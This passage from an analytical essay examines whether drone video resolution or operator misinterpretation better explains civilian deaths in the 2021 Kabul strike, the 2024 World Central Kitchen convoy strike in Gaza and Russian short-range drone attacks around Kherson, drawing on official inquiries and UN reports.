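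Said found a series of errors but no criminal negligence, and the military held that the strike did not violate the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2021) disputed this, citing newspaper reconstructions as compelling evidence that the strike team had not taken all feasible steps. The National Interest's *Pentagon Releases Video of Kabul Air Strike That Killed Ten Civilians* (2022) attributes the error to confirmation bias and haste.

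The legal objection has merit even if the child was hard to see. A figure that might be a child is a reason to look again, and the contents of the package were still a guess.

Outsiders could examine the evidence only because the New York Times sued for it. Its lawsuits led to the release of the video and later of 66 redacted pages from a US Central Command investigation. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), the military never completed that investigation.

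### The World Central Kitchen convoy, April 2024

In the Gaza strikes, the operators were right about one thing they saw and wrong about others, so each claim needs its own check. The table, based on Binskin's account, lists what they or their commanders concluded from the night-time video.

| Conclusion from the feed | Could the feed support it? | What Binskin found |
|---|---|---|
| A man on an aid truck fired a weapon | Yes, the video showed it clearly | He was a locally hired guard |
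| The gunmen belonged to Hamas | No, video does not show membership | Nobody had proved it, though he could not rule out a link |
| A driver put a gun into a charity vehicle | Doubtful at night | The Israeli military admitted the mistake the next morning |
| The charity's vehicles were Hamas vehicles | No, unless something else confirmed it | They carried seven aid workers, and the gunmen had left in another vehicle |

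The supposed gun is the hardest to classify. Investigators recognised the mistake after studying the video, which suggests that the operator had misread a visible object. But by then they knew that the people in the vehicles were aid workers, which could have changed how they interpreted the same few pixels. Settling this would also require a blind test.

The World Central Kitchen vehicles had the charity's logo on their roofs. Chris Cobb-Smith, a former British artillery officer, told CNN (2024) that the Israeli military would have had total visibility of the cars, including the logo. Bellingcat wrote in *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers* (2024) that the roof markings were likely visible, depending on the camera. Israeli investigators later concluded that the operators could not see the markings at night.

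The investigators' explanation is plausible if the drones were using thermal cameras, which don't show most printed markings. In daylight video, a logo 1 m wide would span about nine pixels in the shared example and would probably be visible as a patch, even if it wasn't readable. Binskin does not say which band the cameras used or how far away they were, so readers can't check the calculation, but he watched the unedited footage. He recommended using markers visible in drone video by day and night, and giving the military the vehicles' GPS positions.

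Other information could have prevented the attack, however poor the picture was. The charity had given Israeli officials details of its vehicles, photographs of its staff and its planned route, but senior headquarters did not pass these to the brigade and the drone operators. When the brigade raised concerns about armed men, liaison officers tried to reach the charity, which had to relay messages through its headquarters in the United States. The attack seems to have begun before this process finished.

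The brigade also disregarded information it had. The division commander had prohibited further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. After the vehicles left the warehouse, the gunmen drove north while the charity's workers drove west. One drone followed the gunmen for about three minutes and recorded up to four of them entering another building. The brigade staff nevertheless decided that the charity's vehicles had become legitimate targets. They attacked the first vehicle, then the second and third as survivors moved between them, without identifying the people again. Binskin concludes that the first strike was probably a misidentification and that the later ones broke Israeli procedures. The staff could have followed those procedures without higher-resolution video.

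Binskin found no evidence that the Israeli military had knowingly attacked aid workers, though he had no investigative powers. The Israeli military dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three others. Cobb-Smith found it hard to believe the attack was an accident. The Irish Examiner's *'Guilt by association'* reports questions about whether one of the dismissed officers had a political motive, but those questions can't be answered from the quality of the video.

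### Short-range drones in Ukraine

Operators in southern Ukraine have attacked civilians they could apparently see clearly. United Nations human rights monitors analysed 3,030 civilian casualties of short-range drones up to April 2025, including 395 deaths. In *Deadly Drones* (2025), they attribute 89% of these casualties to Russian attacks on Ukrainian-controlled territory.

A separate UN body, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, examined more than 300 published videos of attacks around Kherson and established where 124 of them took place. Its report, *They are hunting us* (2025), concludes that the operators had a good view of visibly civilian targets, mostly in daylight. It classifies the attacks as war crimes and the killings as the crime against humanity of murder.

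These drones come much closer than the one in the shared example. If a drone with a 1920-pixel camera and a 40° field of view hovered 100 m from a person, each pixel would cover about 3.8 cm and the person would span 20 pixels instead of 7. A hovering drone can also wait and look again. In October 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported that drones had often watched places for long periods before attacking. It had examined over 500 videos and found the same pattern along more than 300 km of riverfront.

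The videos are strong evidence about the attacks they show. Many include the on-screen flight data of DJI's commercial drones, which normally appears on the pilot's controller and not in the file the camera saves, so these clips are probably close to what the operators saw. But people linked to the attacking units chose which videos to publish, and they may have preferred the clearest. The videos therefore can't show how often operators had a good view across all attacks.

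Survivors' accounts help to show what operators could see. A 68-year-old man told the UN monitors that he got out of his car when he noticed a drone following it. He pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show he was unarmed, but the operator dropped an explosive on him. The monitors also recorded 29 attacks on ambulances and their crews. An ambulance is several metres long and carries distinctive emblems, so recognising one in daylight requires far less image detail than identifying a rifle.

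The monitors suggest that in other attacks, operators may have assumed that men were soldiers. About two thirds of the drones' civilian victims were men, compared with 50–55% for other weapons in the Kherson region. Differences in who goes outdoors could also explain part of the gap, since shells and bombs kill people inside their homes too.

The monitors also found that soldiers on both sides had used civilian cars, and that Russian soldiers had worn civilian clothes. An operator who sees a man in civilian clothes therefore can't be sure that he is a civilian. But under the law, the operator must treat him as one if in doubt, and the monitors stress that one side's failure to distinguish its soldiers from civilians does not release the other from its duties.

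Much less evidence is available about Ukrainian attacks. The monitors verified 61 civilian deaths from short-range drones in Russian-occupied territory, but Ukraine had not published footage for them to review. The commission could not corroborate Russian allegations because Russia did not give it access or answers.

In June 2026, 89 civilians were killed and 588 injured near the front line, mostly by short-range drones, according to UN News (2026). *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, states that these drones harmed more civilians that month than in any other since the full-scale invasion. In *UN*, a report for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, Pitsuriak and Kovalenko quote the commission's chairman as saying that published videos and texts still point to deliberate attacks.

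### Whether misinterpretation matters more than resolution

These cases support a serious objection to focusing on the limits of the video feed. Analysts reported children in Uruzgan, the Sangin video showed which way the men were firing, and the Kabul camera recorded a child. In each case, the useful information had already reached somebody's screen. The people watching a sharper picture would have had the same expectations. The attacks in Ukraine also show that a clear picture does not protect civilians from an operator who is willing to kill them.

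The objection is correct that better cameras would not have been enough, but how much they help depends on how often operators disregard what they can see. The earlier calculation assumed that operators could settle 44 of 100 wrong nominations from the feed, or about 95 with the camera zoomed in. The table shows how many they would catch under the lenient rule if they also disregarded some of the visible errors. The shares disregarded are invented.

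| Visible errors disregarded | Caught with the original feed | Caught with the zoomed feed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 95 |
| A quarter | 33 | 71 |
| Three quarters | 11 | 24 |

If operators disregard a quarter of the visible errors, zooming in catches 38 more wrong nominations, while perfect attention to the original feed catches 11 more. If they disregard three quarters, zooming in catches 13 more and perfect attention 33 more. No inquiry into these strikes has published the measurements needed to tell which case was closer to what happened.

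Poor pictures may also make misinterpretation more likely. The Sangin pilot first wondered whether he was looking at animals, and he took the blobs for enemies only because he expected to find insurgents. That expectation would have been harder to maintain if he had seen American helmets and packs. This is a reasonable inference rather than a measured effect, and it does not apply to an operator who already knows that the target is a civilian.

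Inquiries may also find human errors more easily than limits in the video feed. Chat logs and interviews show who ignored a warning, but investigators need technical records and tests with observers to identify what the feed couldn't show.

A limit in the video feed established in this way would explain why an operator failed to recognise a civilian, but it would not excuse the attack. If the video leaves real doubt and no other evidence resolves it, the operator has to treat the person as a civilian. The limit also would not excuse a commander who knows that the camera cannot show emblems at night and orders an attack because no emblem is visible.
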